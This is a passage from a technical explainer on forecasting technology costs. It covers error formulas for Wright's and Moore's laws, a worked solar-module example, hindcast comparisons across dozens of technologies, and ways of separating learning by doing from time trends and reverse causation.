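Each shock has a variance of σ², and independent variances add up, so together the shocks contribute τσ². The estimate ω̂ has a variance of σ² divided by the sum of the past X², and multiplying ω̂ by G multiplies that variance by G². The total is

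variance = σ² × (τ + G² / sum of past X²)

If cumulative production has always grown at the rate r and continues to do so, G is rτ and the sum of past X² is mr². The growth rate cancels out:

variance = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

A record of T years has T − 1 yearly changes, so m is T − 1. Including the correction for correlated shocks gives the version that Lafond and colleagues recommend for practical use:

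variance ≈ σ² × (1 + ρ)²/(1 + ρ²) × (τ + τ²/(T − 1))

This is an approximation for long forecasts from long records. In their solar forecast, it gave almost the same ranges as the full formula.

At first, most of the error comes from the shocks. The error in the exponent has a smaller effect, but it shifts every year's forecast in the same direction, so the variance it adds grows with τ² rather than τ. The two contributions become equal when the forecast extends as many years ahead as the record covers, which is only five years for a record of five yearly changes.

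Farmer and Lafond derived the same expression, τ + τ²/m, for Moore's law. So under steady growth, knowing production makes a forecast more precise only if it reduces σ.

Production data help more if past growth was uneven. A boom or a slump makes the X values more varied, which increases the sum of X² for a given average, so the exponent can be estimated more precisely. But cumulative production is smoother than annual production. According to an approximation derived by Lafond and colleagues, when production grows 10% a year on average, the growth rate of the cumulative total fluctuates only about 22% as much as that of annual production. This is one reason why most industrial records contain so little information about the effect of effort. Forecasting a boom from a calmer past also increases the expected error, since doubling the future growth rate quadruples the exponent's term in the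 formula.

### Solar modules ten years ahead

Lafond and colleagues' solar module prices cover 41 years. The exponent is −0.380, log cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year (about 37%), and σ is 0.145. The percentages below are calculated from these values and the average ρ of 0.19.

If production keeps growing at the same rate, cumulative production increases 24-fold in ten years, so its natural log rises by 3.18. The log of price changes by −0.380 × 3.18, or −1.21, so the central forecast is e^(−1.21), or 30%, of the starting price.

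In the forecast error's variance, the factor τ + τ²/(T − 1) is 10 + 100/40, or 12.5, of which the shocks account for 10. The variance is 0.145² × 1.37 × 12.5, or 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.60. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the central forecast, from −2.38 to −0.03 in logarithms, or from about 9% to 97% of the starting price.

Even with 41 years of data, the forecast therefore ranges from a price cut of more than 90% to almost no cut, partly because solar's yearly scatter is among the largest in Lafond and colleagues' data. At five years the central forecast is 55% of the starting price, with an interval of 25% to 120%, so a price rise is possible. At 20 years the interval is about 1% to 55%. The ratio of the top of the interval to the bottom grows over time, but the expected decline in price moves both ends down.

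The 30% is a median, so the price is equally likely to end up above or below it. The average is higher, about 36%, because a bad surprise can raise the price by more dollars than an equally likely good one can lower it. A government budgeting for its expected spending needs the 36% figure.

The table shows how much the ten-year forecast depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Central forecast | 95% interval |
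|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 9% to 97% |
| Solar's own ρ, −0.019 | 30% | 11% to 80% |
| ρ of 0.4 | 30% | 8% to 110% |
| Six years of data instead of 41 | 30% | 2% to 390% |
| Cumulative production grows half as fast | 55% | 19% to 161% |
| Future growth uncertain, centred on the old rate | 30% | 8% to 112% |

Solar prices show no sign of correlated shocks, and using the ρ estimated from them alone would rule out the less favourable outcomes between 80% and 97%. But an estimate from one series is unreliable, and when Lafond and colleagues looked for the ρ that best matched past forecast errors, some of their methods gave a value of about 0.4.

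The row for six years of data assumes the same exponent and noise, but with so few points the estimate of σ is poor. The interval therefore uses Student's t distribution, which allows for this error by replacing 1.96 with 2.78. The formula is only rough for records this short, but an interval from 2% to 390% is of little use for planning.

### Uncertainty about future production

The main calculation assumes the forecaster already knows that cumulative production will grow 24-fold. The interval covers shocks to the price and error in the exponent, but not error in the assumed growth of production.

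If the total growth G is uncertain, the variance of the forecast rises by about ω² times the variance of G. The last row of the table shows the case where average growth over the decade will probably be between half and one-and-a-half times the old rate. This raises the top of the interval from 97% to 112%. The effect is modest because ω² is only 0.14, so a large error in production becomes a smaller one in price. With milk's exponent of −2.59, the same uncertainty about production would add about 46 times as much variance to the forecast.

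That row assumes growth is as likely to speed up as to slow down, which is unrealistic for solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would provide all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so deployment has to slow before then. Their median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour if costs keep following Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment paths. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. The same is true in the table, where halving the growth of production raises the central forecast from 30% to 55%, which is well inside the original interval.

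A forecaster can deal with uncertain production in two ways. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) calculates separate cost ranges for three scenarios of the world's energy system. This suits a government comparing policies, because production is partly its own choice. Someone who wants a single range could instead draw many production paths at random and forecast the cost along each. The paths might come from S-curves, which rise slowly, speed up and then level off. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) develops a method for forecasting with these curves, after identifying biases in the standard ways of estimating them.

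The formula also leaves out error from drawing the technology's boundaries badly. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers (machines that use electricity to split water), shows that defensible choices about which regions, variants and components share their experience can give quite different forecasts at the same learning rate. In wind power, for example, Baumgärtner and Farmer found that turbines had become about 4% cheaper a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, had not fallen. Forecasting the two separately puts a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour under the total cost, however cheap turbines become, whereas a single curve fitted to the total would have no floor.

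### Fitting the idea production function

Jones's idea production function is harder to fit than Wright's law because it has two exponents, λ for the effect of doing more research at the same time and β for ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and colleagues compare four ways of estimating the exponents.

The simplest way to fit the model is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. This gives the return to research effort, λ/β, but not λ or β separately. From 1948 to 2014, US total factor productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort grew 5.15% a year, so the return is about 0.27. This is close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues obtained by assuming λ = 1.

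The ratio is reliable only when both growth rates have been steady for a long time. If a field has the same ten researchers every year, their work still improves the technology, but research effort doesn't grow, so calculating the ratio means dividing by zero and the return appears infinite. The ratio also overstates the return, though less severely, when effort has been growing slowly and the technology is still improving quickly because the field is new. For the chess program Stockfish, the ratio was about three times the estimate that Erdil and colleagues got from a fuller method.

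Regression uses the year-by-year data as well. Taking logarithms of the equation for the growth rate gives

log (growth rate of A) = log θ − β log A + λ log R

where A is the level of the technology, R is research effort and θ is the third constant. An ordinary regression program can estimate all three. But a negative growth rate has no logarithm, so the method fails when A falls, as US productivity did between 1976 and 1983.

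A more general problem is that A and R usually rise together. A high λ with a high β then fits about as well as a low λ with a low β, because the extra progress from more researchers cancels the extra difficulty. In Bloom and colleagues' productivity data, the correlation between log A and log R is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues estimate the effective number of observations with a rule of thumb, multiplying the actual number by 1 minus the square of the correlation. By this rule, the 67 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations for separating λ from β.

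Earlier estimates depend heavily on how researchers set up the regression. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists several, including some by Porter and Stern for the OECD countries, which are mostly rich. In the notation used here, one version of their equation implies a β between −0.19 and 0.16, and a version that allows for ideas from abroad implies a β between 0.10 and 0.98. Only the first range includes negative values, which imply self-sustaining acceleration.

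### Maximum likelihood and random shocks

Erdil and colleagues prefer maximum likelihood when there is enough data. The modeller adds random shocks to Jones's equation and searches for the values of the constants that make the observed history most probable. This model allows progress to be negative in some years, so it can be fitted to US data despite the fall in productivity.

In their version, more research effort speeds up both progress and its random variation. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers produces two years' worth of each in one year. The modeller still has to decide whether the random variation is independent for each piece of research, in which case much of it averages out across a large field, or shared by everyone working at the same time. Erdil and colleagues found that this choice substantially changes the estimates, although theory gives little guidance on it.

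The random part may also need to allow for jumps. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. If the model allows only small, normally distributed shocks, fitting it attributes such a jump to other parts of the model, which can bias the exponents.

For US productivity, the best fit had a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. The return, λ/β, was 0.245, close to the simple ratio. Erdil and colleagues then refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data and got a standard error of 17.4 for the return. In theory this standard error is infinite, because β can come so close to zero that λ/β becomes enormous.

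In six of the 100 refits, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those six, the median return was 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. The estimate looks precise only because the modeller ruled out in advance that research has no effect or a harmful one. A formal test could not reject λ = 0. If research effort had no influence, the fitted model would still appear this much better than one without research about 13% of the time.

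The productivity data can therefore give a fairly good estimate of the return if we assume that research drives productivity, but they are weak evidence for that assumption.

Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian methods when they have only one or two measurements of the technology. They start with a prior, a spread of values they consider plausible before seeing the data, and then give more weight to the values that fit the data better. Their prior for λ/β had a 90% range from 0.027 to 37.5, a factor of about 1,400. In each of four areas of software, a single figure for the average growth rate narrowed the range to a factor of between about 3 and 13.

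A single observation narrows the range surprisingly far, partly because of how the prior was set up. Erdil and colleagues chose its time scale so that technology and research would typically grow exponentially together, which already favours values near the simple ratio. The narrower range also holds only if Jones's equation is right for the field, which a single observation can't show. They still prefer this approach to the simple ratio, which relies on the same equation and gives no range.

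### Signs of a bad fit

Several results should make a forecaster doubt a fitted model, even if the curve looks good:

- **The trend is hardly larger than its own error.** Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because they could not show, even at a lenient 10% level, that cost was falling. An exponent from such a series could easily have the wrong sign.
- **ρ comes out at almost exactly 1 or −1.** This happened for cars and beer, among others. Lafond and colleagues take it as a possible sign that the equation is wrong for that product.
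- **A supposed constant changes with the way it is estimated.** Lafond and colleagues' best value of ρ shifted with the number of years used for fitting and the longest forecast they included. They read this as evidence that the model isn't quite right or that the process changes over time.
- **One year decides the result.** The formula for ω gives very high weight to years of fast growth in production, so the forecaster should leave out the most influential year and fit again.
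- **The plausible range for λ includes zero.** This happened with US productivity.
- **λ/β is stable but λ and β are not.** The model may be good enough for a forecast in which research keeps growing at its usual rate, but not for predicting how quickly progress would respond to a sudden change.

A model can pass all these checks and still have error ranges that are too narrow. The modeller chose the constants to fit the past, so past residuals tend to be smaller than future errors. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies that found this, and tested their own error formula on forecasts for years they had left out of the fitting.

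## Testing the models on past technologies

Hindcasting uses past data to test how well a method predicts costs, so a forecaster can assess twenty-year forecasts without waiting twenty years. The forecaster fits a model to data up to a past date, forecasts from there and compares the forecast with what happened. Because the predicted years play no part in the fitting, the test can expose a model that fits well only because it has too many constants. Researchers have run such tests on dozens of products. In the largest tests, Wright's law and Moore's law forecast about equally well, although an earlier, smaller test strongly favoured Wright's law.

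### How a hindcast works

The procedure is much the same for every equation:

1. Choose a product and a past year to forecast from, called the origin.
2. Fit the equation using only the data up to the origin.
3. Forecast the cost in each later year of the record.
4. Score each forecast by its logarithmic error, the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast.
5. Move the origin forward a year and repeat until the record runs out.
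6. Do the same for other products and pool the errors.

Suppose a product cost $10 in 1980 and its cost had been falling 10% a year. Moore's law then forecasts $5.90 for 1985. If the actual cost was $7.40, it was 1.25 times the forecast, an error of 0.10 in base-10 logarithms. With logarithms, the same percentage error counts equally for a product that costs a thousand dollars and one that costs a cent. A cost of twice the forecast also counts as the same size of error as a cost of half the forecast.

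A 13-year record yields 28 forecasts if each one uses six years of data. The first six years leave seven years to predict, the next six-year window leaves six, and so on down to one. But these are far from 28 independent tests. If an oil shock permanently raises the product's cost in year 10, it spoils every forecast made before the shock for a date after it.

Technologies with long records supply a disproportionate share of the forecasts. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, milk's record of almost 80 years accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about a fifth. They found that giving every technology equal weight didn't change the results qualitatively.

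### Six equations on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran the first large comparison of the six cost equations. For each forecast origin, they fitted a line to the levels of all earlier data, which produced 37,745 forecast errors in total. They removed Nordhaus's equation because it overfitted.

Among the remaining five models, Wright's law did best and Moore's law was a close second. Goddard's law, which uses only annual production, was significantly worse at short horizons, and Sinclair and colleagues' equation was worse at long ones. Moore's law also did somewhat worse than Wright's law at long horizons, where the difference was borderline statistically significant.

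Nagy and colleagues concluded that cumulative production contains some information that annual production lacks, which suggests a learning effect. But Goddard's law wasn't much worse, so they thought economies of scale mattered too. Annual production rarely fell by much in their data, and products whose production did fall would test Goddard's law better.

They measured error as the square root of the size of each logarithmic error, because this quantity grew roughly in a straight line as forecasts reached further ahead. It started between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the equation, and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 with each year of the forecast. They summarise this as growth of about 2.5% a year, but that figure describes the square root of the logarithmic error, not the percentage error in cost. Squaring the number and then raising 10 to that power gives the error in cost. The table does this for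 a starting value of 0.175 and a rise of 0.025 a year.

| Years ahead | Square root of log error | Log error | Typical error in cost, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 2.9 |

An error of a factor of 1.5 means that the actual cost is typically about 50% above the forecast or a third below it. That is tolerable for a product whose cost falls 10% a year, because the cost falls by a factor of 2.9 in ten years and the forecast still gives the right scale of change. If the cost falls only 3% a year, it falls by a factor of less than 1.4 in ten years, which is smaller than the error.

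The error of about 10% after only one year looks large. Part of it comes from fitting levels instead of yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond fitted yearly changes and report that this was more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

The choice of technology affected the errors far more than the choice of equation. For the same starting error, a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.15 for the technology whose errors grew most slowly and about 2.1 for the one whose errors grew fastest. Across the five equations, the factor ranges only from about 1.5 to 1.6. Nagy and colleagues estimated that the variation between technologies was roughly ten times the variation between equations. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

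Farmer and Lafond found that the costs of products that improve quickly also scatter more around their trends, which explains some of this variation. By their fitted line, a product whose cost falls 5% a year has a yearly scatter of about 6%, while one whose cost falls 20% a year has a scatter of about 19%. They knew of no reason to expect this. One possible explanation they suggest is that investing in technology involves a trade-off between risk and return, as investing in shares does.

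### Are the errors as large as they should be?

A hindcast can also test the error formula. If the formula is right, about 95% of outcomes should fall inside its 95% ranges. Ranges that are too narrow can do more harm than a central forecast that is slightly off.

Farmer and Lafond tested this for Moore's law on 53 technologies, forecasting up to 20 years ahead from just five yearly changes in cost. They divided each forecast error by the size the formula predicted, so that they could pool errors for technologies as different as transistors and milk. If the formula is right, the pooled errors should follow a single Student's t distribution.

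Because the forecasts overlap, ordinary significance tests would be misleading. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated thousands of data sets with the same number of technologies and the same lengths of record, ran the whole procedure on each, and looked at how far the errors deviated from the curve by chance.

The squared errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as predicted, but they were about twice as large as independent yearly shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that 63% of each shock carries over into the following year. The errors then passed the test at every horizon, but their distribution had the wrong shape when Farmer and Lafond instead used 25%, the average they had estimated from the cost records.

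Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% figure because it matched the errors, so the match is partly built in. Still, a single figure had to fit the errors at all twenty horizons, which it could have failed to do. The gap between 63% and 25% could come from poor estimates on short records, or from trends that drift over time, which would increase the errors in a way the formula doesn't account for. Farmer and Lafond couldn't tell whether their model was correctly specified.

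Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes. The improvement was about as large as the formula predicts for trends that never change. For forecasts ten years ahead, the formula implies that using 16 yearly changes instead of four should cut the squared error by more than half. If trends often changed, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. The forecasts showed no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although fewer technologies had records long enough to test this.

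Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise for Wright's law on 51 of the same technologies. This was a stricter test than the one for Moore's law, because they used the average carry-over in their cost records, 19%, instead of choosing a value to match the errors. The errors were still compatible with the formula. The researchers note that they tested only whether the errors could have arisen if Wright's law were true, not whether the same errors could arise if the experience curve were spurious.

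### Wright's law against Moore's law

Lafond and colleagues also compared the two laws by scoring both sets of forecasts on the same scale. Wright's law was only slightly better. When one law forecast too low a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Sahal's identity explains most of this similarity, since cumulative production grew at a fairly steady rate for most products.

Wright's law and Moore's law are easiest to tell apart for products whose cumulative production grew unevenly. In Lafond and colleagues' data, growth was most uneven for laser diodes, wind turbines, magnesium, titanium sponge (the raw form of the metal) and polystyrene. If production drives cost, Wright's law should account for the yearly changes in these products' costs better than Moore's law, which assumes a constant rate of decline. It does for titanium sponge, with a scatter of 0.075 against 0.099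 for Moore's law. The two are practically tied for magnesium, and Wright's law leaves more scatter for the other three. These results don't obviously favour effort over time as the explanation for falling costs, though five products are too few to decide the matter and the figures only describe the fit to past data.

An earlier study reached a very different conclusion. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) tested Wright's law on 12 technologies, including solar modules, the Ford Model T, memory chips and Brazilian ethanol. The published version, *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve* (Alberth, 2008), added forecasts based on time and called those based on cumulative production "vastly superior".

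Alberth measured how far ahead forecasts were in doublings of cumulative production instead of years. About 130 forecasts were for one doubling ahead, which typically took two to six years, and their average error in logarithms was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At six doublings the average error was only about 5%, but those forecasts covered just four technologies, so they are limited evidence.

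It isn't clear why Alberth found so large an advantage for Wright's law when the later studies found almost none. The data sources overlap a good deal, since the database behind the later studies drew on several of the same papers, but the selection differs. Alberth looked for technologies that were still growing, and three of the 12 (Brazilian ethanol, combined-cycle gas turbines and nuclear power) are among those that Farmer and Lafond later dropped for lack of a clear downward trend. Forecasts based on time would do poorly for such technologies. The later studies cover four or five times as many technologies, which is a good reason to give them more weight.

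Alberth's case studies also show that a small error in cost can be large for some purposes. For gas turbines, the six forecasts that looked two doublings ahead ranged from 18% below the actual cost to 10% above it. Errors that size are large relative to the total decline in the cost of the turbines' electricity, which was only about 22% over the entire record of almost four doublings.

Governments often want to know how much it will cost to subsidise a new technology until it can compete, and estimating this magnifies errors further. Suppose a product's cost has to fall to a quarter of its present level. With a learning rate of 20%, cumulative production has to double 6.2 times, reaching 74 times its present level. With a rate of 18% it has to reach 127 times, and with 22% only 48 times. For Brazilian ethanol, producers had already received about 70% of the total subsidy by the time the experience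 curve could predict that total to within a factor of ten.

Alberth tried giving recent years more weight, in case the learning rate had shifted. This reduced the average bias but generally made the errors more spread out. It improved the forecasts for ethanol but worsened those for gas turbines. A forecaster can't tell in advance whether the extra weight will help, because a few bad years look the same whether they are a lull or a permanent change. Alberth's results fit Farmer and Lafond's finding that older data are usually worth keeping.

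### Successful products and known production

All of these tests use samples that make the models look better than they are. Researchers assembled the data from available records, often papers about learning curves, which rarely cover products that never got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias for this reason, and suspect that the old rule of a 20% saving per doubling came from the same bias. Alberth likewise acknowledges that all 12 technologies in the sample had been at least somewhat successful.

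Farmer and Lafond's filter adds to the problem because it keeps only products whose costs fell significantly over their whole record, which a forecaster couldn't have known when making the forecast. Nuclear electricity is the clearest example of what the filter leaves out. Its cost in the United States generally rose by a factor of two or three, while the price of a solar module fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Both were new technologies in the 1950s, and both might have looked promising. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. The hindcasts therefore show how well the models work for products that kept improving, but not how likely a new technology is to be one of them.

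Another bias in the comparison between the two laws favours Wright's. A hindcast of Moore's law uses only data from before the forecast date. Lafond and colleagues' hindcasts of Wright's law, like Alberth's, also use the actual production of later years, because the aim is to test the link between production and cost.

A real forecaster doesn't know future production. With the solar exponent of −0.38, someone who expected cumulative production to double in ten years would have published a forecast that the price would fall to 77% of its starting level. If cumulative production in fact grew 24-fold, a hindcast would use that growth and judge Wright's law as if the forecast had been 30%.

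This has happened in practice, though in the opposite direction. Alberth describes a 2004 review by Schaeffer of old predictions for solar power, some from engineers and some from learning curves. Neither kind was very accurate, partly because forecasters had assumed that the growth of recent years, sometimes as high as 50%, would continue, and it didn't. Schaeffer still thought the learning curves had generally done better than the engineers, who had been far too optimistic.

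Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, even with the true production figures. If forecasters also had to predict production, Wright's law might well do worse than Moore's for a given date.

### Solar forecasts made in advance

A published forecast is a harder test than a hindcast because nobody can adjust the method after seeing the answer. Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The ranges show the expected size of the error and are not 95% intervals, so a fair number of outcomes should fall outside them.

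A fall from 6 cents to 2 in ten years is a drop of two-thirds. The forecast also included an immediate drop, because solar costs in 2009 were above the long-term trend line. The energy researcher Gambhir told Quartz that solar's cost had in fact dropped 80% in ten years. That is a round number, but it is about what the forecast implied, and possibly a larger drop.

Module prices alone don't show whether households got their electricity for 6 cents. Modules are only one part of a home system, and Farmer and Lafond note that the other costs had fallen more slowly. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of electricity from industrial-scale solar at about two-thirds of the residential cost, so the price at a large solar farm should be compared with a forecast of about 4 cents, not 6.

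Farmer and Lafond made a separate forecast for solar modules, starting from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013. They expected the price to keep falling about 10% a year, with roughly a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula gives a median of 22 cents for 2026, in 2013 dollars, and a 95% range from about 4 cents to $1.21. That range includes almost any plausible price, so one correct forecast is weak evidence for the method. This is why they pooled thousands of forecasts.

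### Models against experts

The usual alternative to these models is to ask experts, which is called expert elicitation. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested both methods on six energy technologies. They took past expert forecasts, used Wright's law and Moore's law to make forecasts from the same period, and checked both sets against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges included the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer to it.

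Both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, caused by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Farmer and Lafond had found that forecasts slightly overestimated progress at long horizons. Both results can be right, because the six energy technologies were judged in a single year and were all affected by the same policies. If those policies made every forecast too pessimistic, the six outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

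The experts were also overconfident. Meng and colleagues found that the experts' ranges for costs in 2030 were generally narrower than the models' ranges. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of old forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with too many outcomes outside the stated ranges. The errors go in both directions. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Gambhir thinks experts hold back from forecasting very large falls in the cost of solar power because they fear ridicule.

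Experts may be more useful for rating a technology's design than for estimating its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024 for technologies too new to have a learning curve. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much builders have to customise it for each site, and the researchers then look up the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings. When Sievert and colleagues checked the method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but they checked only three technologies, and a wide enough range could overlap with actual costs even if the method were poor.

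To estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels, Way and colleagues used forecasting methods that researchers had backtested (or hindcast) on more than 50 technologies. They applied these methods to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, and concluded that a rapid transition would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with keeping a fossil-fuel system, even without counting the damage from climate change.

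Hindcasts of single technologies only partly support such an estimate, because the cost of an energy system is a sum over many technologies. Its likely error depends on whether the forecasts for those technologies tend to err in the same direction. The results for 2019 suggest that they do, and Meng and colleagues say future methods should better handle correlations between technologies.

A more recent application of Wright's law will be testable within a few years. *From Sputnik to Starship* fits the law to the cost of launching payloads into orbit, using data up to 2025. Assuming the total mass launched keeps growing 13.3% a year, the paper's central forecast is for the cost per kilogram to fall from roughly $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade and to $300 by 2040.

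These figures imply that cost falls about 16% a year, faster than cumulative payload grows. The Wright exponent must therefore be around −1.35, a learning rate of about 60%. Only a few products in Lafond and colleagues' data have an exponent that steep, mostly products such as milk and cars, whose cumulative production was growing slowly. The study also found that the learning rate increased around 2010, so a forecaster who fitted the curve to earlier years would have expected much less progress than occurred.

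## Telling the effect of effort from the effect of time

Wright's law forecasts costs fairly well, but that doesn't show that production lowers them. Clancy proposes a thought experiment in which the cost of solar panels falls 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to how many panels anyone makes. If the number of panels installed also happens to double every two years, the data will fit an experience curve perfectly, with a learning rate of 20%. Forecasts from that curve will be accurate as long as both trends last. But if a government paid to double installations ahead of schedule, the cost would not fall any faster.

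Forecasters can ignore this problem only if they assume business as usual. To predict what happens when effort speeds up, slows down or responds to a policy, they need to know how much of the fall in cost comes from effort.

### Why smooth growth hides the cause

Nordhaus's equation has a rate h at which cost falls for reasons unrelated to production, and an exponent for the effect of cumulative production. If cumulative production grows at the same rate every year, no regression can separate the two effects, because of Sahal's identity.

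Uneven growth in production helps separate the effect of effort from the effect of time, but Lafond and colleagues showed that most of the fluctuations are smoothed out in cumulative production, because even a bad year adds something to the total.

How much this matters depends on whether the regression includes a time trend. Let σ be the yearly noise in cost, m the number of yearly changes, r the average yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production and s the standard deviation of that growth. The standard error of the exponent is roughly

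σ / √(m × (r² + s²)) without a time trend

σ / √(m × s²) with one

Steady growth (r) counts as evidence about the effect of production only if the model has no time trend. Adding one leaves only the fluctuations (s) as evidence. The table applies these formulas to three products from Lafond and colleagues' data, ignoring any correlation in the noise and assuming that σ stays the same when the trend is added.

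| | PVC plastic | Solar modules | Titanium sponge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation in growth of annual production | 0.136 | 0.202 | 0.518 |
| Fluctuation in growth of cumulative production | 0.024 | 0.133 | 0.196 |
| Wright exponent | −0.41 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Standard error without a time trend | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Standard error with a time trend | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The three exponents are almost equal, and they all look precise when the model has no time trend. Adding a time trend makes the standard error for PVC larger than the exponent, so 21 yearly changes are almost no help in determining whether producing PVC makes it cheaper. Titanium sponge production was erratic enough that its data could, in principle, separate the effect of production from the effect of time.

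A single large change in effort can do the same job. Suppose a product's cumulative production grows 10% a year while its cost falls 6% a year. The government then places large orders, cumulative production grows 20% a year, and cost falls 8% a year. Treating these percentages as logarithmic rates, we now have two equations:

0.06 = h + 0.10 × b

0.08 = h + 0.20 × b

Here b is the Wright exponent with its sign reversed. Solving gives b = 0.2 and h = 0.04, so the true learning rate is 13%. Fitting a plain experience curve to the first period would give b = 0.06/0.10 = 0.6, which implies a learning rate of 34%.

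### When falling prices raise demand

That calculation works only if something other than the change in cost caused the change in effort. Suppose production has no effect on cost, and a discovery in another industry speeds up the fall in cost from 6% to 8% a year. Buyers respond to the lower price, and production growth rises from 10% to 12% a year. The same two-equation method now gives b = 0.02/0.02 = 1, a learning rate of 50%, when the true rate is zero.

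This is reverse causation, in which progress causes production. Nordhaus built a small model of it. Let p be the yearly rate at which the price falls, g the yearly growth of production, and z the growth in demand that would occur at constant prices. The elasticity ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls 1%. Price follows cost, and production follows demand:

p = h + b × g

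g = ε × p + z

An analyst who fits a plain experience curve measures p/g. Solving the two equations gives

p/g = (h + b × z) / (ε × h + z)

Nordhaus illustrates the result with an elasticity of 1, demand growth of 4% a year and progress unrelated to production of 1% a year. If production has no effect, the true exponent b is 0, but the formula gives an estimate of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. If b is 0.25, the estimate is 0.4, which implies a learning rate of 24% when the true rate is 16%.

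The formula also shows that, under steady growth, buyers' response to prices doesn't bias the exponent by itself, because p/g equals b when h is zero, whatever the elasticity. The error comes from crediting production with progress that had other causes. Reverse causation is a problem when growth fluctuates, because the analyst then needs to know whether demand or technology caused the fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues describe a simulation of this from Thompson's 2012 survey of learning curves. In the simulation, cost depended only on time and on random disturbances that persisted for a while, and demand responded to price, but the regressions still found an effect of experience.

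Nordhaus then applied the equation to data on American business from 1948 to 2007. When he regressed productivity on cumulative output alone, he got an exponent of 0.278, or a learning rate of about 18%. Adding a time trend raised the exponent to 2.149, or a learning rate of 77%. To match average productivity growth, the second estimate requires productivity to have fallen by about 7% a year for reasons unrelated to output, which is implausible.

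Nordhaus repeated the exercise for 34 industries. Without a time trend, only four had an exponent between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible. Adding a time trend changed the estimates so much that their correlation with the earlier ones was 0.009. Using broad industries rather than single products may have made the results worse than usual, although he chose industries whose output and prices statisticians measure well.

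He worried mainly about computer models that search for the cheapest way to supply energy. In such a model, building a wind turbine today makes all later turbines cheaper, so the model subtracts the future savings from today's cost. If the assumed learning rates are too high, the model overestimates these savings and favours whichever technology's learning rate is most overestimated.

### Other explanations and their traces

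Reverse causation is only one rival to learning from production. The rivals predict different things when production changes suddenly.

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Experience lowers cost | Outside orders speed up the fall in cost, which continues after annual production drops |
| Lower prices raise demand | Cost falls before sales grow, and outside orders don't affect it |
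| Expected sales prompt research | Cost responds to research that firms begin when they expect more orders, and a one-off order has little effect |
| Economies of scale | Cost falls when annual production rises and goes back up when it drops |
| Spillovers from other industries | Cost falls even when the product's own production is flat, often in several products at once |

The 221 specialty chemicals in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* are the best example of expected sales leading to R&D that lowers costs. Without the company's R&D records, they would look like a clear case of learning by doing. This is less of a problem for a government than reverse causation, because subsidised demand can still lower costs. But firms have to expect the demand to last, so a large order with none after it could lower costs less than hoped.

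Economies of scale are easier to test. Using data on 37 chemical products, Lieberman found that economies of scale were statistically significant but small compared with the learning effect. Learning tracked the industry's cumulative output and cumulative investment, not calendar time. This seems to favor effort rather than time as the explanation, but the correlations between time, production and cumulative production in Lieberman's data all exceeded 90%, so the result depends on the small part of each variable that moved independently.

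A time trend is a poor measure of spillovers, because it also includes everything else that the modeller left out. Lafond and colleagues review several studies in which the trend turned out to partly reflect some kind of effort, such as spending on research or new machinery. Söderholm and Sundqvist found that in renewable energy the time trend tended to pick up the effect of research. Bahk and Gort, using data on individual factories, found that the effect of calendar time disappeared or reversed when they added a measure of how new the machinery was.

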